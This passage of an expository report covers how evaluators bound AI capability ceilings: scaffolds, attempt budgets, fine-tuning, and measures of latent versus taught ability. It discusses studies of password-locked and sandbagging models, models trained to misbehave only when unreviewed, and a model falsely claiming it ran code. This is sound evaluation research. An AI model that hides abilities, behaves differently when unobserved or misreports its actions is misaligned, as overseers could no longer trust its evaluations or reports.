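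The choice of scaffold alone can change a score greatly. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a comparison on 89 tasks in which one fixed model scored from 20% to 80% depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it ran in. They also tested a very small language model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on software with nine planted flaws. The full system found all nine. It included a pattern matcher for suspicious code, a hand-written collection of exploits and a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs. Without the handcrafted parts, the same model found no flaws that the researchers could confirm by a crash, although it cited the right line of code for two. Nine flaws in one target make a small test, but the full system's perfect score plainly reflects the scaffold more than the model.

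The problem is worst if evaluators permit every procedure, including unlimited training, because the ceiling then provides almost no information about the model under test. Enough training can overwrite whatever the model learned before, so the ceiling would show what a network of that size and design could learn. An untrained network of the same design would have the same ceiling. A scaffold could also pass every task to a stronger model.

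### What a declared set restores, and what it costs

Stating the permitted procedures makes the question definite again. "How many of these tasks can this model solve with any prompt, these tools, no further training and a hundred attempts each?" has a true answer, even though people chose the conditions and even if nobody ever finds it. *CreditAudit* (2026) similarly writes a model's expected correctness as a function of both the question and the interaction protocol, and calls capability "not a protocol-free constant".

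The right set of procedures depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, distinguishes a user who asks once from one who asks the same question in hundreds of ways. A small set of procedures is enough for a claim about a novice with a chat window, but a claim about a well-funded team needs a much larger one. The novice's ceiling cannot be higher than the team's if the team can do everything the novice can. It may be much lower, since the AI Security Institute reports that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

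*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) gives the closest formal counterpart to the ceiling. Liu starts with all the decision rules that a system's information and tools could support, then takes the subset that the system can carry out within a budget, such as tokens or time. The lowest error in that subset is the best the system can do at that budget. Liu uses a minimum error and the ceiling is a maximum score, but the idea is the same. More reasoning lets the system carry out more of the rules in the full set, while a new tool or new evidence changes the set itself.

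In Liu's example, the task is to say whether two random bits differ. A system that sees only the first bit is right half the time at best, however long it reasons. Showing it the second bit makes a perfect score possible. But at a given budget, a system that sees both bits may do worse, for example if the only rule it can carry out within that budget always gives the wrong answer. Adding a tool can therefore lower the best achievable score at a fixed budget, unless the system is still allowed to run without the tool.

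Liu also derives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable error, for a finite set of situations and actions. The rules that evaluators have run give only the upper bound. The lower bound requires test policies already known to be within a stated distance of the best possible. Evaluators rarely know that, just as a physicist with only a trial state does not know the second energy level needed for Temple's inequality.

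If the set of conditions is declared, the answer covers only those conditions. A ceiling for prompting alone does not limit what someone could do by fine-tuning. The answer also goes out of date. If the set is a fixed list of scaffolds, the model's ceiling never changes, but attackers will gain methods that are not on the list. If the set is "all publicly known methods", it grows as people publish new ones, and the ceiling may rise. An old lower bound remains true in both cases, but an old judgement that the ceiling was not much higher may not.

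Readers therefore need to know when an evaluation took place. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 records of papers that evaluated language models and found that only 18.4% of those with full text gave the date. Among full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about one testing configuration. Yet they estimate that about half of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general.

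### How the budget changes the quantity

A model that solves a task on 1% of attempts looks nearly incapable if it gets one try. The probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one success is 63%. The chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts as follows:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
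|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

These figures are for a single task. An average of 1% over 100 tasks could mean that the model has a 1% chance of solving each task, in which case 100 attempts at each would raise the expected score to 63%. It could also mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 99, so extra attempts would add nothing. Evaluators need the success rate on each task to tell these cases apart.

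The rule for combining attempts matters as much as their number. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, the mean score is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and the chance that most attempts succeed is practically zero. Counting any success makes sense when the user can recognise one. An attacker can see that a program has crashed, but someone with a hundred conflicting medical answers may have no way to pick out the right one. Counting any success also rewards guessing. Ten random guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question include the right answer 94% of the time.

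Token budgets have a similar effect, though its size varies from one test to another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. These are the average gains over the budgets that evaluators typically use:

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
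|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the models were told whether their answers were right, and 9.3 points when they were not. An evaluation that gives such feedback is a poor guide to what a user could achieve without it.

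McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of compute instead of as one number at one budget. The ceiling then becomes a curve that can never fall as the budget grows, because a procedure with a large budget may stop early. A particular procedure's score can still fall. On HealthBench, some models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, which lowered their scores because only the last submission counted.

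With unlimited attempts, the ceiling becomes trivial again. If a model has any chance of producing the right answer, enough attempts will almost certainly produce it. A claim that counts any success therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts.

### A general definition of capability

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, give a definition broad enough to include the ceiling. They describe a task as two things: a probability distribution over items, such as questions or tool-use scenarios, and a judge that turns an item and the model's output into a result. Running a given model on a task produces results with some probability distribution. For a family T of tasks, a capability is any functional

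C_T : F → V_T

that depends only on those distributions of results. A functional here is a rule that assigns a value to each model. F is the class of possible models and V_T is the set of possible values.

In the arithmetic example, each sum a + b is a task with a single item, and the judge returns 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The full list of the model's error rates, one for each sum, is a capability in this sense, and so is the highest error rate on any sum.

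The ceiling fits this definition if each permitted procedure counts as a task, with its prompt and tools included in the items. When answers are either right or wrong, the ceiling is 1 minus the lowest error rate in the family. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski regard a capability as an intrinsic property of the model relative to the chosen family, and distinguish it from the method evaluators use to estimate it. This agrees with the reply to the objection about a fixed objective, since the model determines the value of the ceiling once the family is chosen.

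The distribution over items also solves a problem with fixed lists of tasks. If the task set is a list of 100 questions and any prompt is permitted, one permitted prompt contains all 100 answers, so the ceiling is 100% for any model that can copy. Forbidding evaluators to look at the answers does not lower this ceiling, because the supremum covers every permitted prompt, regardless of who might write it. A distribution avoids the problem if it can produce far more questions than a prompt has room to answer.

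The definition treats the model as fixed, so a fine-tuned copy is a different member of F. Evaluators who permit fine-tuning must take the supremum over every model the permitted training could produce, and state the data and compute allowed. Whether the training taught the ability or only brought it out is a separate question.

### What to declare

Several groups have drawn up reporting standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for the evaluations in AI developers' model reports, beginning with chemistry and biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with that standard and found that all three were weak on listing elicitation conditions in detail. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a definition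 of what the test measures, its scope, and how scores are combined. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist and estimate that reporting its three core items (the exact model version, the level of capability claimed and the reasoning setting) would take about two sentences.

Most of these items record what the evaluators did. To state a bound on the ceiling, evaluators also need to state which procedures were permitted, because these usually far outnumber the ones anyone tried. The model and all the numbers in the following example are invented.

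| Condition | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn whether a skilled attacker with a modest budget could use the model to exploit memory flaws |
| Model | Larch 2, version of 3 August 2026, from the developer's own service, with safeguards off |
| Tasks | Short C programs with one planted memory flaw each, from a generator that can produce billions |
| Scoring rule | The model must supply an input that crashes the program at the planted flaw |
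| Combining attempts | Any success counts, and the model sees the result of each attempt |
| Permitted procedures | Any prompt of up to 20,000 tokens, any reasoning or sampling setting, and any scaffold that uses only a shell, a compiler and a debugger |
| Excluded procedures | Fine-tuning, other AI models and ready-made flaw scanners |
| Budget | 10 attempts and 2 million tokens per program |
| Procedures tried | 12 combinations of prompt, settings and scaffold, compared on 300 programs |
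| Final test | The best combination, run once on 120 new programs |
| Result | 42 programs solved, or 35% (95% confidence interval 27% to 44%) |
| Dates of testing | 10 to 28 August 2026 |

The final test uses new programs because the best of the 12 combinations probably leads partly by luck. The International Network suggests holding back 20–30% of the items for this test as a starting point.

These evaluators can say that the ceiling is very probably at least 27%, but not that it is at most 44%, because the confidence interval describes only the combination they ran, and a thirteenth combination might do much better. The lower bound also applies to an attacker who can make a thousand attempts or fine-tune the model, since that attacker could still use the tested combination. An attacker who gets only one attempt could have a far lower ceiling, so the bound does not apply to them.

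## Telling a latent ability from one that was taught

Fine-tuning is one of the strongest elicitation methods. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) recommends fine-tuning over other methods. But training can add an ability that a model lacked. If a model fails a test but passes it after evaluators train it on a thousand worked solutions, they know the trained copy has the ability but not whether the original had it in some hidden form.

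Whether an ability is latent or missing affects how much work an attacker would have to do. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a little data and computing power may be enough to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a missing one takes more information. Two models with the same score before training can differ in this way.

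Fine-tuning changes the model being measured, but choosing a trial state does not change the Hamiltonian. If a physicist raised hydrogen's nuclear charge from 1 to 1.1 partway through a calculation, the exponential with c = 1.1 would give −0.605 hartree, which is correct for the altered atom but below hydrogen's −0.5. Likewise, a fine-tuned copy's score is a lower bound on the copy's ceiling, but the original model's ceiling may be lower than that score.

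Physicists can sometimes correct for such a change. If the added term changes the average energy of every state by at most v, it moves E0 by at most v, so adding v to an upper bound for the altered system gives an upper bound for the original. Evaluators have no such rule, because a tiny change to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can raise its score by many points. They need another way to judge how much the training contributed.

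### What the model could reach before training

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within limited budgets for sampling, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it only makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and as creation if it adds new ones. Donoway and others call creation "teaching".

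The definition needs the word "practically" because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and almost every possible token has a probability above zero. If a correct proof is 1,000 tokens long and each token has a probability of 10%, the model has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of writing that proof, which is too small to count as an ability to write it.

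Li and Liu describe a model's possible behaviours as a landscape with three kinds of region. Basins hold behaviours that appear reliably in ordinary use. Tails hold rare behaviours that turn up with enough sampling, such as a solution found on 1% of attempts. Barriers block behaviours that depend on a series of unlikely steps. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it completes the task about once in ten billion attempts. With a checker that confirms each step before the model goes on, it needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total.

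Li and Liu hold that this kind of search and checking can expand what a model can reach, so a gain that depends on them may count as creation. An evaluator who permits such a checker would put the same task within the model's ceiling from the start, since the model itself has not changed. In Li and Liu's account, behaviours to which the original model gives zero probability lie beyond the barriers, and training can produce them only by adding something new, such as demonstrations or tools.

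The type of training doesn't settle whether an ability is new. Li and Liu reject the common description of supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, which may come from a stronger model and contain methods that the weaker one would never have found. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs, but it may only amplify answers that the model could already produce, though rarely. They suggest checking whether the original model produces the behaviour when it gets many more attempts. Evaluators can do this before they train anything.

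A positive result is good evidence that the ability was there, but a negative one is harder to interpret because accessible support depends on the sampling method, scoring and budget. Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no unique way to estimate it. Rare successes may appear only under a large budget, so the same training could count as teaching under a small budget and elicitation under a large one. A password-locked model may also fail every attempt without the password, even though its ability is intact.

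### A different variational principle

Li and Liu also use a variational principle, but not the Rayleigh-Ritz one. Let p0 be the original model's probabilities for its possible answers and q the probabilities after training. Each answer y has an energy E(y), which is low for the answers that the training favours. Many training methods then approximately minimise a quantity called the free energy:

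F(q) = average of E under q + β KL(q‖p0)

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p0. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two are the same. The constant β sets how strongly the training penalises this movement. The minimum is at

q*(y) = p0(y) e^(−E(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training thus multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends on the energy. Take a model that gives the right answer 1% of the time, and let the energy be −1 for the right answer and 0 for every wrong one. With β = 1, training raises the 1% to only 2.7%. With β = 0.2 it becomes 60%, and with β = 0.1 it is over 99%. So a dramatic rise in a score can come from reweighting alone. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero for any β.

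Substituting q* into the free energy gives

F(q) = −β log Z + β KL(q‖q*)

so F(q) is never below −β log Z. This is a one-sided bound too, but it bounds a training objective. The Rayleigh-Ritz principle has no penalty for moving away from a reference, and its minimum is the lowest energy itself. Here the penalty keeps some probability on whatever the original model tended to produce. The value −β log Z therefore doesn't tell an evaluator the best score that the model could reach. Li and Liu themselves treat the physical vocabulary as shorthand, and do not claim that language models are thermodynamic systems.

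### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model had to learn. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is the amount of information the model absorbed from the training data that helps it with new examples.

They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of training questions with their answers, called labels, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the labels one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so more probable labels take fewer bits. After each label, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. As the copies improve, later labels usually take fewer bits.

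The total cost includes some information that the model never absorbs, because even the final model cannot predict every label. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓn) − n × L

Here ℓi is the number of bits needed to encode label i using the model just before it trains on that label, and L is the average number of bits per label that the final model needs on a separate test set. Alice and Bob can go through the same examples several more times to improve the model without sending more bits, because Bob already has the labels.

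In an invented example, two models each train on eight four-option questions. Both start by guessing, which gives the right option a probability of 25% and a log loss of 2 bits. Both end with an average log loss of 0.5 bits on new questions, equivalent to giving the right option a probability of about 71%.

| Cost of each label (bits) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
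| Model A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.5 |

The final models would each need 8 × 0.5 = 4 bits for eight new questions. The EDL is therefore 6 − 4 = 2 bits for model A and 11.5 − 4 = 7.5 bits for model B. Testing the models before and after training would show no difference between them, but model A reached the final level after two examples, as we would expect if it could already do the task and the examples only specified which task to do.

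If the labels were random, each one, including the last, would take 2 bits to encode, and so would any new label. The EDL would be 16 − 16 = 0, even if the model later memorised all eight answers. Donoway and colleagues recommend this random-label test as a check on real measurements.

A few examples can be enough because they may only have to select among methods the model already has. If there are 1,024 equally plausible methods, ten yes-or-no examples that each rule out half of the remaining methods leave one. A single example can do the same if only the right method predicts its label. The model would have given that label a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the label carries 10 bits of information. Donoway and colleagues overstate this when they write that a label with little entropy can, on average, carry more information about the method than its entropy. A yes-or-no label can carry 10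 bits when it is surprising, but it cannot carry more than one bit on average.

### How the two cases differ as the data grow

If model A trained on 16 questions instead of eight, the extra eight would add nothing to its total EDL, so its EDL per example would drop from 0.25 to 0.125 bits. Donoway and colleagues expect this steady decline when training elicits an ability the model already has, but they expect EDL per example to rise before falling when training teaches a new one.

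They illustrate the rise with a task of many separate facts, each of which the model must see once to learn. With 100 facts, each saving 1 bit per question once learned, their formula gives an EDL per example of about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. Early examples help little because most new questions are about facts the model has not yet seen, and late ones because they mostly repeat facts it has already learned.

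Learning the answer format can distort this pattern. A model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is", which lowers its loss without improving its answers. EDL per example can then fall for a while even when the ability is new. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

In their preview of the experiments, the researchers report the expected patterns in several families of models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most direct test, they taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, and then measured how much information it needed for a task that used the skill. That amount fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the task changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. The researchers knew the skill was present because they had taught it, but evaluators have no such independent knowledge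 for most abilities of interest.

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

EDL also depends on the training method. If the learning rate is too low, the model improves slowly and many labels still take their full number of bits to encode, which raises EDL even if the model ends up equally good. A badly tuned run can therefore make a latent ability look like a new one. Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the training method fixed in comparisons. Their analysis so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

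EDL can also be low because the task is easy to learn. A secret four-digit code contains 13.3 bits, and a model that has never seen it can learn it from one example. So a small amount of information suggests a latent ability only if a model without the ability would need much more. Training such a model on the same data would test this.

### Training a handful of parameters

Another approach limits how many parameters training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), several of the same researchers trained randomly chosen parameters and kept the rest fixed. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If full fine-tuning raised a model's score from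 40% to 80%, recovering 50% of the gap would bring it to 60%, and recovering 95% would bring it to 78%.

The 100 trained parameters are a negligible share of each model's total. At 16 bits each, they hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Choosing them at random adds no information about the task, so everything the training added to the model fits in those 200 bytes. If 200 bytes are far too few to describe how to do the task, most of the ability must have come from the original model.

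*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further by training only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. Fixed random patterns spread their effect through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 91% of the school word problems in the GSM8K test. The paper's text gives a starting score of 76%, but a table gives 88.2% for this model and 76% for a smaller one, so the true gain may be under 4 points. The average over GSM8K and five harder mathematics tests is more informative. Training the 13 numbers raised that average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%.

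With the same 13 numbers, supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% on GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues found that it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that supervised training teaches the model every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, while a reward contains little except whether the answer was right. An evaluator who tried only supervised training with 13 numbers might have concluded that the model had little hidden ability.

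Program length is another possible measure of how much adaptation a model needs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, given a model the program may use. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt models to mathematics, translation and instruction following. Models that had only been through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach strong performance. After later training, less than a kilobyte could be enough.

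Each of these measurements is an upper bound on the minimum needed to recover an ability. If 10,000 parameters are enough, the minimum is at most 10,000, and a better method may need only 13. Evaluators can therefore show that an ability takes little to recover, but not that it takes a lot. Similarly, they can show that a model solves a task, but failing to get a solution doesn't prove that the model never could.

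### Hidden behaviours

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to behaviours. Almost any chatbot can flatter its users, for example, but models differ in whether they tend to do it. The paper's results are therefore about tendencies, and don't directly show whether the method would detect a hidden ability.

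They first trained five copies of the model Qwen3-8B, each to show a bad habit only when its instructions implied that nobody was reviewing its answers. One agreed with faulty reasoning, for instance, and another failed to mention obvious dangers. Each had a control trained to behave well in the same situations. Ten kinds of attack, which planted text at the start of the answer or asked the model to play another character, did not distinguish the models with bad habits from their controls.

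Kane and colleagues then trained each pair on 450 open examples of the habit, without the instructions that triggered it, and updated only a random fraction of the parameters. At 5%, all five models with a habit showed it more strongly than their controls did. For most habits, the difference was largest when they trained 3 to 10% of the parameters. If they trained too few, neither model learned anything, and if they trained too many, the control also learned the habit and the difference disappeared.

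Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had deliberately put into the model. An earlier search over a huge number of prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. They trained the model on examples of all three behaviours, using an adapter, a small set of added weights, rather than training the whole model. With 5% of the adapter's trainable parameters, the false claims about code reached 0.64 of their level under full training, and the other two behaviours reached 0.00.

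The useful fraction varied a good deal. Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model that expresses distress in some long conversations, needed 15 to 25% before it separated clearly from two other models. Leaving long tasks unfinished, one of the five artificial habits, separated best at 10 to 50%. When Kane and colleagues compared the five models with one another at 5%, even the model with this habit struggled to learn it. An auditor who used only that fraction and had no matched control could have missed the habit. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses something.

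### What an evaluator can conclude from cheap recovery

Successful fine-tuning shows what people with the same access, data and skill could achieve. If evaluators raise a model's score by training 100 parameters, an attacker who can do the same will get the same result. This holds whether the training revealed the ability or taught it, so evaluators may not need to distinguish the two when they assess misuse.

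Success after a little training is strong evidence that the original model had a latent ability if the training could add only a little information, learning the task from scratch would take much more, and a comparable model without the ability does not improve under the same training. Without the last two conditions, the task may just be easy to teach.

The number of training examples is a poor measure of how much information they contain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, after supervised training on 1,000 samples. It concludes that the most natural explanation is that the reasoning ability was "already present in the pretrained weights", and that pretraining sets the true ceiling on what later training can achieve. The first conclusion is plausible, but 1,000 samples could also teach a model something new.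 If each solution were 4,000 tokens long, for illustration, the samples would contain 4 million tokens, or 250 kilobytes of information at half a bit per token. The conclusion about a ceiling doesn't follow either, because later training may be able to teach an ability that it cannot elicit.

Ordinary users may be unable to bring out even a latent ability. The evaluators know that a small change to the parameters brings it out, but there may be no prompt that does the same, or only a password that nobody will guess. A score after fine-tuning is therefore not a lower bound on the best score that users can get without fine-tuning.

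Researchers have not agreed on how few resources recovery must take to suggest that an ability was latent. A single cutoff would be hard to defend because experiments show that the requirement varies with the training method, the model and the task. Reinforcement learning and supervised training can differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in the resources they need on the same model. At every size of update, Morris and colleagues needed fewer parameters for Qwen models than for Llama models, perhaps because Qwen had met similar problems in pretraining. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) found that a small image model needed more trainable dimensions to sort pictures into 100 categories than a model of nearly the same size needed for 10.

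The answer also depends on how much of a performance gap must be closed. Training up to 100 parameters may close half of a gap, while closing 95% of it takes thousands. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fits a smooth logistic curve to the recovery, with no break to mark where elicitation ends. Donoway and colleagues do report different limits on how much information each trained parameter can usefully absorb, about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. But they observed these limits in particular experiments, and they call the theoretical basis an open question.

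There may be no sharp line between a latent ability and a taught one. A model that has learned 90 of the 100 facts behind a task needs only the other ten, so further training both elicits the ability and teaches part of it. An evaluator can report how much information that training added and how a control performed, and leave readers to judge how much of the ability was already there.

The evaluators of the invented Larch 2 could use a control in this way. Suppose they retrain 100 random parameters, and the share of new programs the model solves rises from 35% to 60%, against 70% after full fine-tuning. An older model stays at 5% with 100 retrained parameters but reaches 68% with full fine-tuning. They can report that Larch 2 probably had most of the ability before the training, and that anyone who can retrain 100 of its parameters in the same way can bring it out. But they had excluded fine-tuning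 from their permitted procedures, so the lower bound on the ceiling they declared is still 27%. To raise it, they would need a prompt or scaffold that does as well without any training.

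## Searching harder and measuring what the search misses

Evaluators of the hypothetical Larch 2 tried only 12 combinations of prompt, settings and scaffold, and their scores don't show how much a longer search would add. To find out what a search tends to miss, researchers deliberately hide an ability in a model and measure how much of it the search recovers.

### What to try, and in what order

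Evaluators usually do best to start with the methods that take the least work, because a misunderstood instruction or a wrong answer format would also spoil the results of those that take more.

| Method | Main cost | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | A little staff time and some test runs | The model misreads the task, refuses it or answers in the wrong form |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Someone who can do the task has to write them | The task is easier to show than to describe |
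| Scaffold and tools | Programming | The task involves running code, looking things up or correcting mistakes |
| More attempts | Computing power, in proportion to the number of attempts | Each attempt has a small chance and any success counts |
| Fine-tuning | Access to the parameters, plus good solutions or a reliable way to grade answers | The model has the ability but no known prompt brings it out |
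| An independent team | Staff time for a second search | The first team has run out of ideas |

The search can take considerable staff time. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine five models without training them, and another 80 in a second phase that permitted training. How much work fine-tuning takes depends on what training data the evaluators have. For tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good worked solution. When they had no solutions and could only mark the model's own attempts right or wrong, one of their methods generated 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all.

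Increasing the number of attempts comes late in the table because it multiplies the runs needed for every comparison. But the best procedure for one attempt may not be the best for many. Suppose scaffold A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while scaffold B has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, A scores 50% and B scores 10%. With 20 attempts, A still scores 50%, but B reaches about 88%. Dropping B after the first comparison would miss this, so evaluators should keep several different candidates for the later comparisons.

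The methods also have different uses. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning does not show how much tools or a scaffold would add. Fine-tuning can still be useful when the claim excludes it, as with Larch 2. If a little training raises the score sharply, the evaluators have reason to keep looking for a prompt that does the same. An independent team helps most if it starts without the first team's notes, because people who have read the same advice tend to try the same things.

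### Small changes with large effects

Trying another procedure cannot lower the best true score found so far, but the new procedure by itself may do worse than the old one. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) edited the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt) of password-locked models. In one model, editing five well-chosen layers recovered all of the hidden performance. Editing all of the roughly 23 candidate layers recovered only 45%, because so many changes disrupted the rest of the computation.

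The same experiments show that a search may get partway to the right setting with almost no gain in performance. If hidden abilities behaved like the energy of a trial state, where the error shrinks with the square of the distance, an edit that went 40% of the way would recover 64% of the missing performance, because the remaining 60% of the distance would leave only 0.6², or 36%, of the error. Le and colleagues moved a small model's activations in steps from their locked values to their unlocked ones. Accuracy hardly changed over the first 40% of the way, rose steeply at around 61% of the way, and then levelled off. An evaluator who stopped at 40% would have concluded that the method did not work. Le and colleagues think some earlier attempts to edit activations failed for this reason.

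The step might be less sharp for prompts than for edits to a model's internals, but a short prompt can also have a large effect. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### Why a plateau is not a ceiling

Suppose that successive rounds of elicitation bring Larch 2 to 20%, 31%, 34%, 35% and 35%. The ceiling could still be well above 35%, because the evaluator's prompts may have something in common that keeps the score down. Similarly, the antisymmetric guesses for the particle in a box level off far above E0 because their shared antisymmetry excludes the ground state.

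Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three chatbots and found none in which a miracle or an unexplained coincidence solved the problem. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the chatbots gave them in 80% to 87% of trials. The study was small, one person judged all the outputs, and nobody would doubt that a chatbot can write about a miracle. It still shows that repeating one kind of prompt hundreds of times can miss an ability that a different prompt would reveal.

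The test itself can also cause a plateau. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for limits on what one language model can convey to another in words. They tested 1,270 concepts that people use to judge texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labelled texts according to a concept, and another had to work out the concept from the labels. Using 14 models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, they plotted performance on each concept against the models' general ability. They compared the results with a reference level set by simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Performance reached the reference level for 321 concepts, was still rising for 884, and levelled off below the reference level for the other 65.

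Spangher and colleagues tested these 65 apparent limits with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, but the test could not show whether the limits were real. GPT-5.6 brought none of the 65 concepts up to the reference level, but it also brought up only one of 65 comparison concepts that had shown no limit. The score measured agreement with the consensus labels of the original 14 models. On simple rules with known answers, GPT-5.6 was more accurate than the strongest of the 14, yet it agreed less with their consensus. A model that applied a concept better than those 14 would therefore lose marks.

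Changing the texts had a clearer effect. Of the 65 concepts, 41 concern humour, and the original test used short jokes from Reddit. Some of these concepts, such as a persona that runs through a writer's work, cannot appear in a one-line joke. Spangher and colleagues repeated the test on published humour pieces of 250 to 1,500 words. With one model, they could compare 17 concepts on both kinds of text, and 15 improved. Comparison concepts did not improve on average. At least part of the plateau therefore came from texts that lacked the concepts the models were supposed to find.

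Those plateaus appeared as models became more able, whereas an evaluator usually sees a plateau when putting more effort into testing one model. In both cases, it is worth checking whether the scoring rule may be marking down better answers or the task may be leaving out something the model needs.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Spangher and colleagues also estimate how much better a prompt could become. They break prompts into fragments that each improve the score, such as an instruction to avoid filler words, and run several searches for more of them. If new searches mostly turn up fragments that are already on the list, few probably remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest. If the searches have found S different fragments, f1 of them exactly once and f2 of them exactly twice, the estimated total is

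S + f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1))

Suppose the searches have found 40 fragments, 12 of them once and five twice. The formula gives an estimated total of 40 + 132/12 = 51, so about 11 have not been found. The formula tends to underestimate the total.

To turn this into a score, Spangher and colleagues plot the best performance against the number of fragments found and extend the curve to the estimated total. If the best performance were 70% with 40 fragments and the extended curve reached 71% at an estimated total of 51, the search would have missed about one percentage point. They tested such predictions on completed searches by hiding the later part of each. Predictions eight fragments ahead had a median error of about 0.02.

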